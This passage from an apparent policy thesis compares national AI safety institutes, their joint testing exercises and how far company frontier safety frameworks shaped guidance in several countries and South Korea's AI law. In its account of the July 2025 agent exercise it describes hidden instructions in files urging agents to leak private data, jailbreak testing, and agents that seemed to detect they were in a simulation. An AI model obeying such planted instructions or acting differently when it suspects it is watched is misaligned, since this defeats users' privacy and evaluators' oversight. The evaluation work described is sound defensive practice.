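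The table compares the British institute with seven others and with China's counterpart. Budgets come from CFG, which gives none for Japan, South Korea, Australia, India or China. The record of joint testing comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which coded what each member did in the network's three published exercises.

| Body | Home and task | Budget | Models tested | Methods and tools |
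|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Science and technology department; tests before and after release, safety research | Over £100 million at the start, with yearly funding secured to 2030 | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements; all three joint exercises | Inspect (testing software), HiBayES (statistical analysis) |
| US | NIST; tests, guidelines and standards | $10 million for 2024/25 | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements; one joint exercise | NIST AI 800-2 (evaluation guidance), software for hacking tests |
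| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency; design of evaluations, research for standards | – | Its own runs in one joint exercise | Translated test sets |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre; testing, safe design, labelling of AI content | S$50 million grant in 2022 | All three joint exercises | Moonshot (testing software), guides for human scorers |
| Canada | Federal industry department; research and evaluation | C$50 million over five years | No recorded runs in joint exercises | Guidance on what evaluators should disclose |
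| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute; testing and research | – | Its own runs in one joint exercise | Tests of how model size and settings affect safety |
| Australia | Industry department; monitoring and testing of new capabilities and harms | – | Its own runs in two joint exercises | National release of the network's guidance |
| India | A hub for work at universities and research bodies, announced in January 2025 | – | Outside the network | None in the joint exercises |
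| China | AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing research bodies launched in February 2025 | – | Outside the network | None in the joint exercises |

The clearest divide is in access to unreleased models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 together. They ran "separate but complementary" tests and, NIST reported, shared the findings with OpenAI before the model's public release in December 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI later agreed to similar tests in both countries.

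All of this is voluntary, as is the White House's 2026 scheme for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Whatever an institute finds, the developer still decides whether the result calls for a safeguard or a halt.

### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises, timed for meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025. The network described the first, a pilot, as a way to learn about joint testing, and accepted that two of its three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, a multilingual test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across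 Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks.

| Exercise | Who ran models | Models | Languages and tasks | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Much better answers in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
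| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia; UK for a cybersecurity strand | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language strand | Ten languages; about 700 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, France, South Korea for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU, Australia for hacking | Two unnamed models as agents in the main fraud and leak tests, two others for hacking | Nine languages with 156 tasks each; 119 hacking challenges | Agents behaved safely in 46 and 23 per cent of fraud and leak tasks on average |

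In the agent test, some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright, so it failed if it began the job and then paused for clarification. Other tasks were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. The agent passed these if it did the job and ignored the instruction. Other language models judged each attempt, followed by people. The automated verdicts differed from the human ones in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. Seah and colleagues also found agents that seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. In English alone, this happened in at least two cases with one model and five with the other. The sample was small and each result came from a single run, so the failure rates are only a rough guide.

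The hacking strand is the best example of a shared method. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office started from identical settings: two sets of challenges, ten attempts at each, the same tools, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Each then changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenges affected success far more than any other setting. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit barely helped. A developer that promises to draw out a model's full abilities has to know which of these adjustments are worth making.

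Methods also improved from one exercise to the next. After the multilingual test, the organisers used two automated judges instead of one, and kept the judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheet to avoid swaying the human scorers. France rewrote the instructions for the automated judge because the original version required it to work out something the organisers already knew. These changes were small, but they count as learning in the strict sense because members made them in response to problems they had seen.

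Part of the agreement on method arose because one institute did much of the work. In the language tests, Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, wrote the scoring guides and led the analysis, which largely explains why the results were consistent. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran models in every exercise, while Canada and Kenya had no recorded runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, and Singapore ran them. The members who ran tests on their own computers are better evidence that the methods spread. Japan and Australia did so in the multilingual exercise, and eight of the ten members have now done so at least once.

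### Methods without thresholds

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that members agreed on at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, make their work repeatable and report their uncertainty. Members left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, evaluators would struggle to say what test score is too high.

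The network's first joint guidance followed in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), published under the network's new initials, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It covers choosing a benchmark, designing and running the procedure, and fixing errors. Its advice on capability elicitation is specific enough to follow. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust the prompts over several runs to reduce refusals, and should record every change and its effect. On the grid used earlier, this advice gives the "full elicitation" element practical content, which the Seoul commitments lacked altogether.

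The guidance excludes red-team tests of safeguards, the interpretation of results, and studies of human uplift, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with a baseline such as an internet search. Company frameworks depend on all three. A capability threshold is a rule for interpreting results, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, is about how much help a novice gets, which an uplift study measures far more directly than a multiple-choice test can.

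It is also unclear how much of this came from the developers. NAAIMES names NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable earlier guidance it builds on, and refers readers who want to test agents to a protocol by METR, among other works. Paul Christiano is a direct link between the developers and the institutes. Anthropic had credited his work as a model for its own policy, and he became head of AI safety at the American institute within 74 days of its launch, by CFG's count. The guidance is at most inspiration on this scale, since only one step of the core sequence has working content. Someone who thinks evaluation science would have produced the same advice without company frameworks could reasonably call it non-transfer.

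The institutes were supposed to work on risk thresholds. In 2024 CFG described the Seoul promise of shared risk thresholds as a common deadline for all the institutes. But none of the joint exercises was designed to produce a threshold, and the guidance covers only measurement.

That fits the prediction, though perhaps for a different reason. In July 2024 the American institute, which had no regulatory powers, published draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advised developers to decide in advance what level of misuse risk would be unacceptable and to release a model only once they had managed that risk. An institute can evidently put thresholds and release conditions in guidance without the power to enforce them, much as the British government did in 2023. The need for ten members to agree is probably a greater obstacle than the lack of enforcement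 power. The network also chose to start with the kind of test that new evaluators were most likely to run first, and may cover harder subjects later.

### Learning or legitimacy

*Policy Transfer in The European Union: Institutional Isomorphism as a Source of Legitimacy* (Radaelli, 1997) offers a different explanation of why public bodies come to resemble one another, taken from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. They argued that organisations copy each other to look legitimate, whether or not the practices they copy work better. They described three routes. An organisation may come to resemble one it depends on (coercive), imitate one that seems successful when it is unsure what to do (mimetic), or adopt what its staff learned in a shared profession (normative).

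Radaelli's main case is the European monetary union. Governments could have designed it in several ways and chose something close to the German system, which was widely thought to have performed best in the inflation of the 1970s. He saw this mostly as imitation, with some coercion because the other economies depended on the German currency. A respected model made the plan acceptable to officials. In corporate taxation, which had no such national model, the member states agreed on very little.

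The British institute could have played a similar role for governments worried about AI and unsure what to do. Imitation is hard to distinguish from learning, since imitators also choose a model that looks successful. But the timing should differ, because a government that is learning should wait for results, or at least build the capacity to test, while one that wants recognition can announce an institute before deciding what it will do.

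Several institutes' foundings look more like the latter. The United States and Japan had both named leaders for their institutes by February 2024. The British institute had then been open for about three months and had few results to study. The EU AI Office received its institute duties when the network was announced. CFG found that more than 104 days after its launch, the office still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientist. China's association brought together existing bodies and seems to have served at first mainly to represent them abroad, where foreign institutes needed a Chinese counterpart.

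Australia, by contrast, tested models before it had a safety institute, whereas a government interested only in status would have created the institute first. For the February 2025 exercise, it ran its own tests in Mandarin with researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, which covers a later agreement to exchange staff, describes the Australian institute as newly created.

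Canada is harder to classify. It had a secure budget but has no recorded model runs, though it did translate and score answers in Cantonese and Farsi and analyse records of the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues note that the records cannot show whether Canada chose that role, and warn that the published reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than anyone else's. The EU AI Office was running hacking tests by July 2025, so an institute that exists only in name at first can develop the capacity for testing later.

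Legitimacy therefore explains the rapid spread of safety institutes better than learning does, but learning better explains their methods, which members revised in response to results. British testing has since given other governments more evidence to learn from. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted "to learn some of the lessons" from the British institute after it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). She had an interest in saying so, but Canada did renew its AI security partnership with Britain that October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries' institutes will share evaluation practice and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

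### After "safety" left the name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute was originally meant to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept voluntary testing for national security risks, but the administration also told it to assess foreign models and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The body that exported testing methods therefore also had to resist some of the rules that other governments might attach to them.

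The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) summarises the official reason as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The network's ten members stayed the same. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), they had aimed to advance AI safety and suggest solutions to minimise harm. By 2026 they were presenting their work as support for measurement and "trusted adoption", and their guidance on automated tests included a company's hiring software as an example.

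Canada and Singapore kept the word "safety" in their institutes' names after Britain and America dropped it, and Australia later gave it to a new institute. Members would probably have dropped the word too if they were simply imitating Britain and America. Dependence more likely explains the network's new name, since the members with the best access to AI models had already renamed their institutes, though there is no direct evidence of pressure.

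The methods survived these changes well. The United States took no part in the agent exercise, held a month after its institute became CAISI, but the other members used CAISI's software for one of the two sets of hacking challenges. NIST later published the network's areas of consensus on its website, and in July 2026 the Australian government released the joint guidance for Australian users in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A test of hacking ability is as useful to a government worried about national security as to one worried about catastrophic accidents. A threshold would have been more vulnerable because it reflects a judgement about how much risk to accept, which a new government may change.

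Access to models proved less durable. Reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had completed a review. The British institute also said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Washington had reversed its request by 12 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain had the best-funded institute in CFG's comparison and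 helped design the shared methods. A newer institute that copied those methods exactly would have even less say over which models it could test.

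## Domestic traditions that govern by guidance

Summits and institute networks can introduce an idea to officials, who then have to write it into their own document, using their country's existing powers, agencies and budgets. In Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and India, the main documents on AI safety are voluntary guidance. All five joined the Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024, which included a plan to identify thresholds for severe risk.

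Page (2000), in *Future Governance and the Literature on Policy Transfer and Lesson Drawing*, calls the country that supplies a policy the exporter and the country that borrows it the importer. A policy depends on conditions in the exporter that the importer may lack. When Britain set up local councils to run job training, it could borrow only a limited amount from Germany because it had nothing like the German Chambers of Commerce, which help to run training there. Page also notes that governments differ in how they combine policy tools, which Rose grouped as laws, money and advice. A country that governs by guidance relies mainly on advice.

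### What makes a policy easy to import

Page summarises seven conditions from Rose's 1993 book under which a programme should travel easily. The table applies them to a frontier safety framework.

| Rose's condition | A frontier safety framework |
|---|---|
| The programme is not unique to its setting | Mostly unmet. Companies wrote the frameworks for the few firms that train the most capable models |
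| Other institutions can do the same job | Partly met. A safety institute can replace a company's testers, but an agency without legal powers can't replace the executive who stops a project |
| Exporter and importer have similar resources | Mostly unmet for testing, which needs specialists, computing power and access to unreleased models. Publishing guidance costs little |
| Cause and effect are simple | Met on paper, since the rule runs from test to threshold to safeguard to halt. In practice, experts disagree about which test score signals real danger |
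| The change is small | Met if the framework is advice, unmet if a regulator can halt a company's work |
| The two places depend on each other | Met. People everywhere use models from a few countries, and stolen weights can cross any border |
| Policymakers share values | Met for general principles, doubtful for how much risk is tolerable |

Interdependence could discourage adoption as well as encourage it. A country that imports its models has good reason to care how developers test them, but it may also decide that American and British testing is enough and spend its own money elsewhere.

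The evidence on shared values is mixed too. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national AI strategies by their goals, methods and principles. They found support for research in 71 and for ethical AI use in 68, but persistent differences over human rights and public participation in decisions. They call this divergence within convergence, meaning that governments adopt similar general language but act on it in different ways. The study covers broad strategies rather than safety guidance, but governments could easily adopt a word like "safety" and act on it in different ways too.

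Under Rose's seven conditions, a framework's wording is easier to transfer than its operation. A ministry can recommend in a few pages that developers test for dangerous abilities, but checking the tests requires staff and access, and enforcing a halt requires a law. Rose does not weight the conditions, so someone who already knows the outcome can usually find one that explains it. The list is more useful for predicting which parts of a framework will transfer than whether any will.

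*Can a lesson be applied?*, a chapter of Rose's 2005 handbook, offers a shorter test with three requirements: space for the new programme among a government's existing commitments, resources to carry it out, and no cultural misunderstanding between what the lesson requires and what the adopting government believes and does. Space matters most for the five countries, because several had published general AI principles or governance guidelines before any company published a safety framework.

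### The pull of earlier choices

Earlier borrowing also limits later choices, an effect political scientists call path dependence. Page's example is nineteenth-century Japan, which turned to Germany for some of its policing because it had already taken its legal and local government systems from there. The Japanese police were first organised on a French model, but their training drew more on German practice, which officials thought better suited to dealing with political subversion. Benson and Jordan list path dependence among the constraints on transfer, along with policy layering, in which governments add new rules without removing the old ones.

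If AI guidance is path dependent, a ministry that has matched its guidelines to an American or international standard would find the next text from the same source easy to adopt. Companies will have trained staff and written procedures around the existing guidelines, and consultants will have built services on them. A safety framework organised around capability thresholds would require a second vocabulary and set of procedures.

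The effect is only a tendency. Stone (2012), in *Transfer and translation of policy*, reports that officials can sometimes overcome path dependence by their own choices. She also describes how borrowed policies change after they arrive, until local institutions shape them more than the original does.

A difference in purpose can have the same effect as an earlier choice. Page recalls that British reformers admired Sweden's independent agencies as a model of efficient management, although Sweden had created them in the seventeenth century to restrict the power of parliament. A borrower with a different purpose should take only the parts that serve that purpose. Anthropic wrote its framework to prevent catastrophes caused by its own models. An official who wants hospitals and banks to use AI with confidence will find the framework's advice on testing useful, but its rule about pausing a training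 run irrelevant.

These arguments lead to three predictions about countries that govern by guidance. First, they should adopt developers' wording readily, since advice is easy to issue and binds nobody. Second, they should fit that wording to instruments they already have, such as management standards and ethical principles. Third, because most of their companies deploy models trained by others, they should turn rules for developers into advice for businesses that use AI. Guidance that borrowed nothing from the frameworks, not even vocabulary, would count against the first prediction, and guidance that linked a capability threshold to a halt would count against the other two.

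### Detailed tests in Japan and Singapore

Japan's main text on testing is the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024). Japan AISI, the national safety institute, wrote it for developers of AI systems and for providers, the businesses that offer services built on them. The guide lists ten qualities to evaluate, including control of toxic output, fairness, privacy, security, explainability, robustness and verifiability. Japan AISI (2026) defines robustness as stable output when a system receives adversarial prompts, garbled data or mistaken input. Verifiability means that people can check a system at every stage from training to use.

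A company can act on this advice. A companion guide to red teaming explains how to plan an attack, carry it out, report the results and draw up improvements, both before release and periodically afterwards. In September 2025 the institute released open-source software for running evaluations based on the two guides. On the grid used earlier for the British guidance, the evaluation step therefore has working content.

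But the Japanese guides have no capability thresholds. Their heading on toxic output covers information useful for terrorism or crime, so a tester might well ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, to find out whether it withholds the answer. Testing under a company framework also assesses how much the underlying model could help someone if its safeguards failed. Red teaming under the Japanese guides therefore does not count as full elicitation on the grid.

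The intended readers help to explain the difference. Japan AISI's *Introduction to "Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety"* (2025) is a presentation for AI providers, which begins by explaining who counts as one and notes that open-source platforms and commercial interfaces now give businesses access to AI functions. Such a provider can filter a chatbot's answers or choose a different supplier, but it cannot pause the training of a model that another company is building.

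Japan's broader text is the AI Guidelines for Business, issued by its communications and economy ministries. According to a column by the company TIMEWELL, version 1.2 of March 2026 is the fourth edition since April 2024. The guidelines give separate advice to developers, providers and business users under ten shared principles, such as safety, fairness and transparency. They also ask organisations that work with advanced AI to follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan led in 2023. The guidelines cover the protection of model weights through the Hiroshima texts, but they set no threshold or condition for stopping.

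The guidelines are also closely tied to American guidance. Japan AISI worked with the United States on two "crosswalks", documents that match the terms and contents of the Japanese guidelines with those of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST framework is a general method for managing AI risks in any organisation, and it predates the company safety frameworks by several months. The crosswalks fit the path dependence account well, because a Japanese company that follows the guidelines can show an American customer how its work corresponds to the NIST framework.

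No direct evidence connects the Japanese texts with the company frameworks, so the grid classifies the Japanese texts as non-transfer. Testing practices could still have passed from developers to Japan AISI through British and American testers. Someone who gives that route more weight could classify the evaluation guide as inspiration. The grades in the table below are based on the 2025 editions, including version 1.10 of Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). In July 2026, the institute revised the guide, updating the evaluation perspectives and adding example test items for AI agents.

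Singapore's guidance comes closer to the template in one respect, by mentioning risk thresholds. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in May 2024, covers nine subjects, including accountability, data, testing, security and incident reporting. For models that could affect national security or society, it suggests more disclosure to governments and leaves room for policymakers to define thresholds above which extra oversight would apply. It doesn't propose a threshold or say what the oversight would involve.

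Even this mention is weak evidence of borrowing from developers. By May 2024 the EU had adopted an AI Act that imposes extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and an American executive order had set a similar threshold for reporting. A drafter could have taken the idea of a threshold from either. The Singaporean text draws its comparisons from other industries. It compares disclosure about models to food labels, and uses cloud computing as an example of how to divide responsibility between suppliers and customers.

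In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. An organisation might restrict which tools and data an agent can reach, require a person to approve certain actions, test the agent before deployment and release it gradually. The advice on evaluation and safeguards is specific enough that an auditor could ask to see the list of permitted tools or the record of approvals.

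The two steps also support each other, since tests show whether the controls work. The evidence supports inspiration at most, although the agentic framework's content alone could suggest partial emulation. The framework's safeguards depend on what an organisation lets an agent do in a particular job, whereas a developer's safeguards depend on what the model can do in any setting. Restricting permissions is also an old practice in computer security, which explains the resemblance at least as well as borrowing from a company framework does.

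### Broad advice in Canada, Australia and India

Canada published its voluntary code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023, eight days after Anthropic published the first company framework. Officials had consulted on the code over the summer, so Anthropic's document is very unlikely to have shaped it. The voluntary commitments that American developers made to the White House in July are a much more plausible source, because both they and the code include adversarial testing, information about a system's limits, and ways to identify AI-generated content.

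Canada's code distinguishes developers, who build a system, from managers, who put it into operation. Signatories promise to assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use, and to apply safeguards in proportion to the risk. Developers of systems for public use also promise adversarial testing and an outside audit before release. Managers monitor systems for harmful effects and keep records of incidents. The commitments on accountability and the timing of tests are concrete, since an outsider could check whether an audit took place. The code does not define "proportionate" safeguards and lets each signatory decide their nature and strength.

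The code has no thresholds or halt conditions. It was meant to serve until Parliament passed a law on AI, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 and the code remained in place. Its wording is general enough to suit a telecommunications company as well as a model developer, and companies of both kinds signed it. That breadth helps a voluntary code attract signatories, though it leaves less room for rules that only a frontier developer would need.

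Australia's guidance started from management standards. Its Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 has ten "guardrails", including an accountable person, a risk management process, testing, human control, record-keeping, and a way for affected people to challenge decisions. The government aligned them with NIST's Risk Management Framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. The first edition focused on organisations that deploy AI. In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption, which succeeded the standard.

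The Australian texts contain a practice loosely similar to the halt condition, in which an organisation sets acceptance criteria for a system and tests it against them before use. For example, a hospital buying software to summarise patients' records might decide that no more than one summary in a thousand may omit an allergy. If the software fails the test, the hospital should not put it into use. Company frameworks similarly fix a standard in advance, test against it and then decide about release.

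The similarity is probably a coincidence. Organisations set acceptance criteria for ordinary software long before frontier AI existed. The hospital's criteria concern the quality of one product and would not show whether the model inside could help someone make a weapon. The grid therefore records that Australia's guidance names the halt on deployment, but still classifies the guidance as non-transfer. The difference is easy to miss when comparing only the diagrams of the two procedures.

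India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and information technology ministry published in November 2025, contain the fewest elements of the template. Their seven principles, or sutras, come from a committee of India's central bank that studied AI in finance. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. The guidelines rely on existing laws for now and recommend a national database of AI incidents, a risk assessment framework suited to Indian conditions, and new bodies to coordinate policy.

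Under India's guidelines, companies should provide ways for people to complain and publish reports on the risks their systems pose in India. An outsider could check whether a company does both, so accountability has a practical meaning. The guidelines recognise malicious use and loss of control as risks, but don't specify which capabilities a developer should measure or at what level to stop. Indian officials had attended the same summits, so they evidently knew of the dangers that company frameworks address, and they treated them as part of a wider list that includes discrimination and a lack of transparency.

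### The five countries on the grid

The table combines each country's documents and grades them by the lenient standard applied to the British text. General advice on cybersecurity counts as naming the protection of model weights. Several cells could reasonably be one grade higher or lower, but no such change would complete the core sequence in any of the five countries.

| | Japan | Singapore | Canada | Australia | India |
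|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Model weight security | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Deployment safeguards | Named | Working content | Named | Named | Named |
| Halting deployment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Halting development | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Full elicitation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
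| Timing of evaluations | Working content | Working content | Working content | Working content | Named |
| Accountability | Working content | Working content | Working content | Working content | Working content |
| Updating | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Main other sources | Hiroshima Process, NIST | Earlier national framework, computer security | Probably the White House commitments | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST | Central bank committee |
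| Degree of transfer | Non-transfer | Inspiration at most | Non-transfer | Non-transfer | Non-transfer |

Accountability is the only element with working provisions in all five countries, and it depends least on having a frontier developer, since any organisation can name a responsible manager or publish a report. None of the five has provisions for halting development, which would apply only to organisations that train models.

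The second and third parts of the prediction hold up fairly well. Each government built on an instrument it already had or on a general standard, and most of the advice suits businesses that deploy AI. The first part holds up less well, because none of the five organised its guidance around the developers' vocabulary of scaling, capability levels and pauses. Their guidance does share terms such as "red teaming" with the developers, but that term came to AI from military and computer security practice, so its use doesn't show that governments borrowed from a safety framework. Governments could have adopted the developers' vocabulary with little effort but mostly didn't, perhaps because they saw no reason to take even the wording of rules that so few local companies could follow.

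### Tradition or industry

A habit of governing by guidance cannot explain why these five texts lack the core sequence, because voluntary guidance elsewhere has included it. The October 2023 British document was voluntary and had all four steps. The American institute's July 2024 draft guidance was also voluntary, and it tied a model's release to a limit on misuse risk.

The presence of frontier developers fits the pattern better. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, and the United States to most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in Japan, Singapore, Australia or India. Officials in a country with a frontier developer can address guidance on pausing a training run to a local company, and can ask specialists there how a capability test works. In the other countries, a halt condition in national guidance would be advice to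 foreign companies that have little reason to read it.

Canada is the awkward case, because it is home to Cohere, a Seoul signatory, yet its code has no thresholds or halt conditions. The code's early date partly explains this, as does Cohere's own framework, which was published later. That framework also lacks thresholds and halt conditions, and the risks METR lists for it include malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. In these respects it is closer to the Canadian code, which Cohere signed in 2023, than to Anthropic's policy.

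If one of the two Canadian texts influenced the other, the government's influenced the company's, because it came first. The texts may also be alike because Cohere sells mainly to businesses, whose worries about AI resemble those of the code's other signatories. Canada would fit the industry explanation if that explanation depended on a country having a developer with a complete framework. But that refinement is based on the Canadian result, so Canada cannot also be evidence for it.

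The British drafters' contact with the people who devised the frameworks may instead explain the British text. A government without a frontier developer could have consulted the same people. Britain may also have had more room for a new instrument, since its general AI policy of March 2023 mainly addressed regulators and left the practices of model developers largely open.

Tradition does explain some of the differences among the five, especially their choice of other sources. Australia started from management standards and produced a list of management duties. Japan drew on the Hiroshima Process it had led and on guidelines already matched to NIST's. Japan AISI's priorities include evaluation methods, international cooperation, the needs of industry, and standards and certification. The last of these will probably strengthen this tendency.

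Later revisions help test these explanations, because twelve company frameworks were available by March 2025. Australia published its shorter guidance seven months later without moving towards thresholds. Japan revised both its business guidelines and its evaluation guide in 2026, and the institute presented the changes to the guide as a response to the spread of AI agents. It is therefore unlikely that these countries left the template out because they didn't know about it. Path dependence is a better explanation, but they still had no frontier developer of their own when they made the revisions, so the industry explanation predicts the same result.

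The word "tradition" also fits some of the five better than others. Singapore has issued voluntary AI frameworks since 2019, and Japan's 2025 AI law carries no penalties for companies. Canada and Australia both planned binding rules, but Canada's bill lapsed when a parliamentary session ended, and Australia dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in December 2025. Both were left with guidance after trying to legislate, and a different election result or parliamentary timetable might have put them in another category.

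The comparison favours industry over tradition but cannot settle the matter, because it covers few countries and all five combine voluntary guidance with the lack of a complete domestic framework. South Korea and China are useful contrasts because both have frontier developers and have gone beyond guidance, South Korea with a general AI law and China with state standards.

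## Where the template entered law or state standards

Unlike ministry guidance, a law has to specify which developers it covers, what they must report and to whom, and what penalties they could face if they don't. Company frameworks cover few of these details, so legislators have to look elsewhere, usually to laws they already know.

Statutes and state-led standards should therefore either turn the template's steps, from threshold to halt, into duties or merge the template with existing legal categories, such as high-risk products, reportable incidents and outside audits. This prediction is loose, because most laws will do some of both. It would fail if a frontier AI law borrowed the companies' vocabulary without giving developers definite duties, or if its design drew on neither the template nor older law. The hypothesis about hierarchy adds little here, since it predicts close copies only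 where a law binds the governments that adopt it.

### South Korea's Article 32

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the act's duties for frontier AI as the first of their kind in the world. This claim is true only among countries, since the EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's began three weeks before South Korea's.

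Frontier safety is a small part of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the act's articles (KLRI, 2026) has 17 on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and ten on ethics and trust. One of those ten, Article 32, covers the safety of the most powerful systems, which the act's implementing decree calls "high-performance" AI. The articles after it cover "high-impact" AI, which is AI used in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring, lending and student assessment. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can belong to both groups, in which case its developer has both sets of duties.

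Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists three conditions that a system must meet for Article 32 to apply: it was trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic calculations used to measure computing power), it represents the state of the art, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Only the first condition is numerical. A compute threshold is easier to administer than a capability threshold, which requires tests, but it is a poor measure of danger because a smaller model trained with better methods can be more capable than a larger one.

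Computing power is also hard to check. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model met the standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three did (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). All three had come out before September 2025, so the two sources must have counted differently or relied on different estimates.

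A developer whose model is covered has two main duties. First, it must run a risk management programme throughout the model's life, identifying risks from research, past incidents and red-team tests. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams assesses these risks and updates the assessment every quarter. The developer then chooses mitigations, which need higher-level approval as the risk rises, and repeats the assessment to see whether they worked. Second, it must have a team that handles safety incidents. After an incident, the developer has 24 hours to notify the science ministry, seven days to describe its first response and 15 days to report the outcome. It must send the ministry documents on both duties within three months of finding that its model is covered.

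On the grid, the evaluation and safeguard steps contain actual requirements, and each depends on the other. The threshold step is only named, because the approval process refers to levels of risk without defining them by what a model can do. In Eichen's account of the duties, a developer must assess the risk again if a mitigation fails, but never has to hold the model back. Developers of high-impact systems must build in an emergency stop that lets an operator switch off a faulty system in use, but no capability test triggers it.

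The Korean government said it considered overseas rules when choosing the 10²⁶ threshold, including an American standard with the same figure. That figure comes from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked the day before South Korea promulgated its act. The rules for high-impact systems, the labels for AI-generated content and the requirement that large foreign companies appoint a local representative all have counterparts in the EU's AI Act. South Korea divides duties for high-impact systems according to the stage of a system's life that each company controls, an approach that came from neither the EU nor the developers. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), an article on the act and social security, describes the law as a mixture of European and American models that leans towards promoting industry.

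That makes the act a hybrid, but its link with the company frameworks is indirect. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit seven months before the vote, so officials knew what the companies had promised. Naver's framework of June 2024 aimed for quarterly evaluations, and the Korean rules now aim for quarterly risk assessments. This similarity proves little because quarterly schedules are common in business, and identifying, assessing and mitigating risks is standard practice in many industries.

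### A light penalty and an unfinished rule

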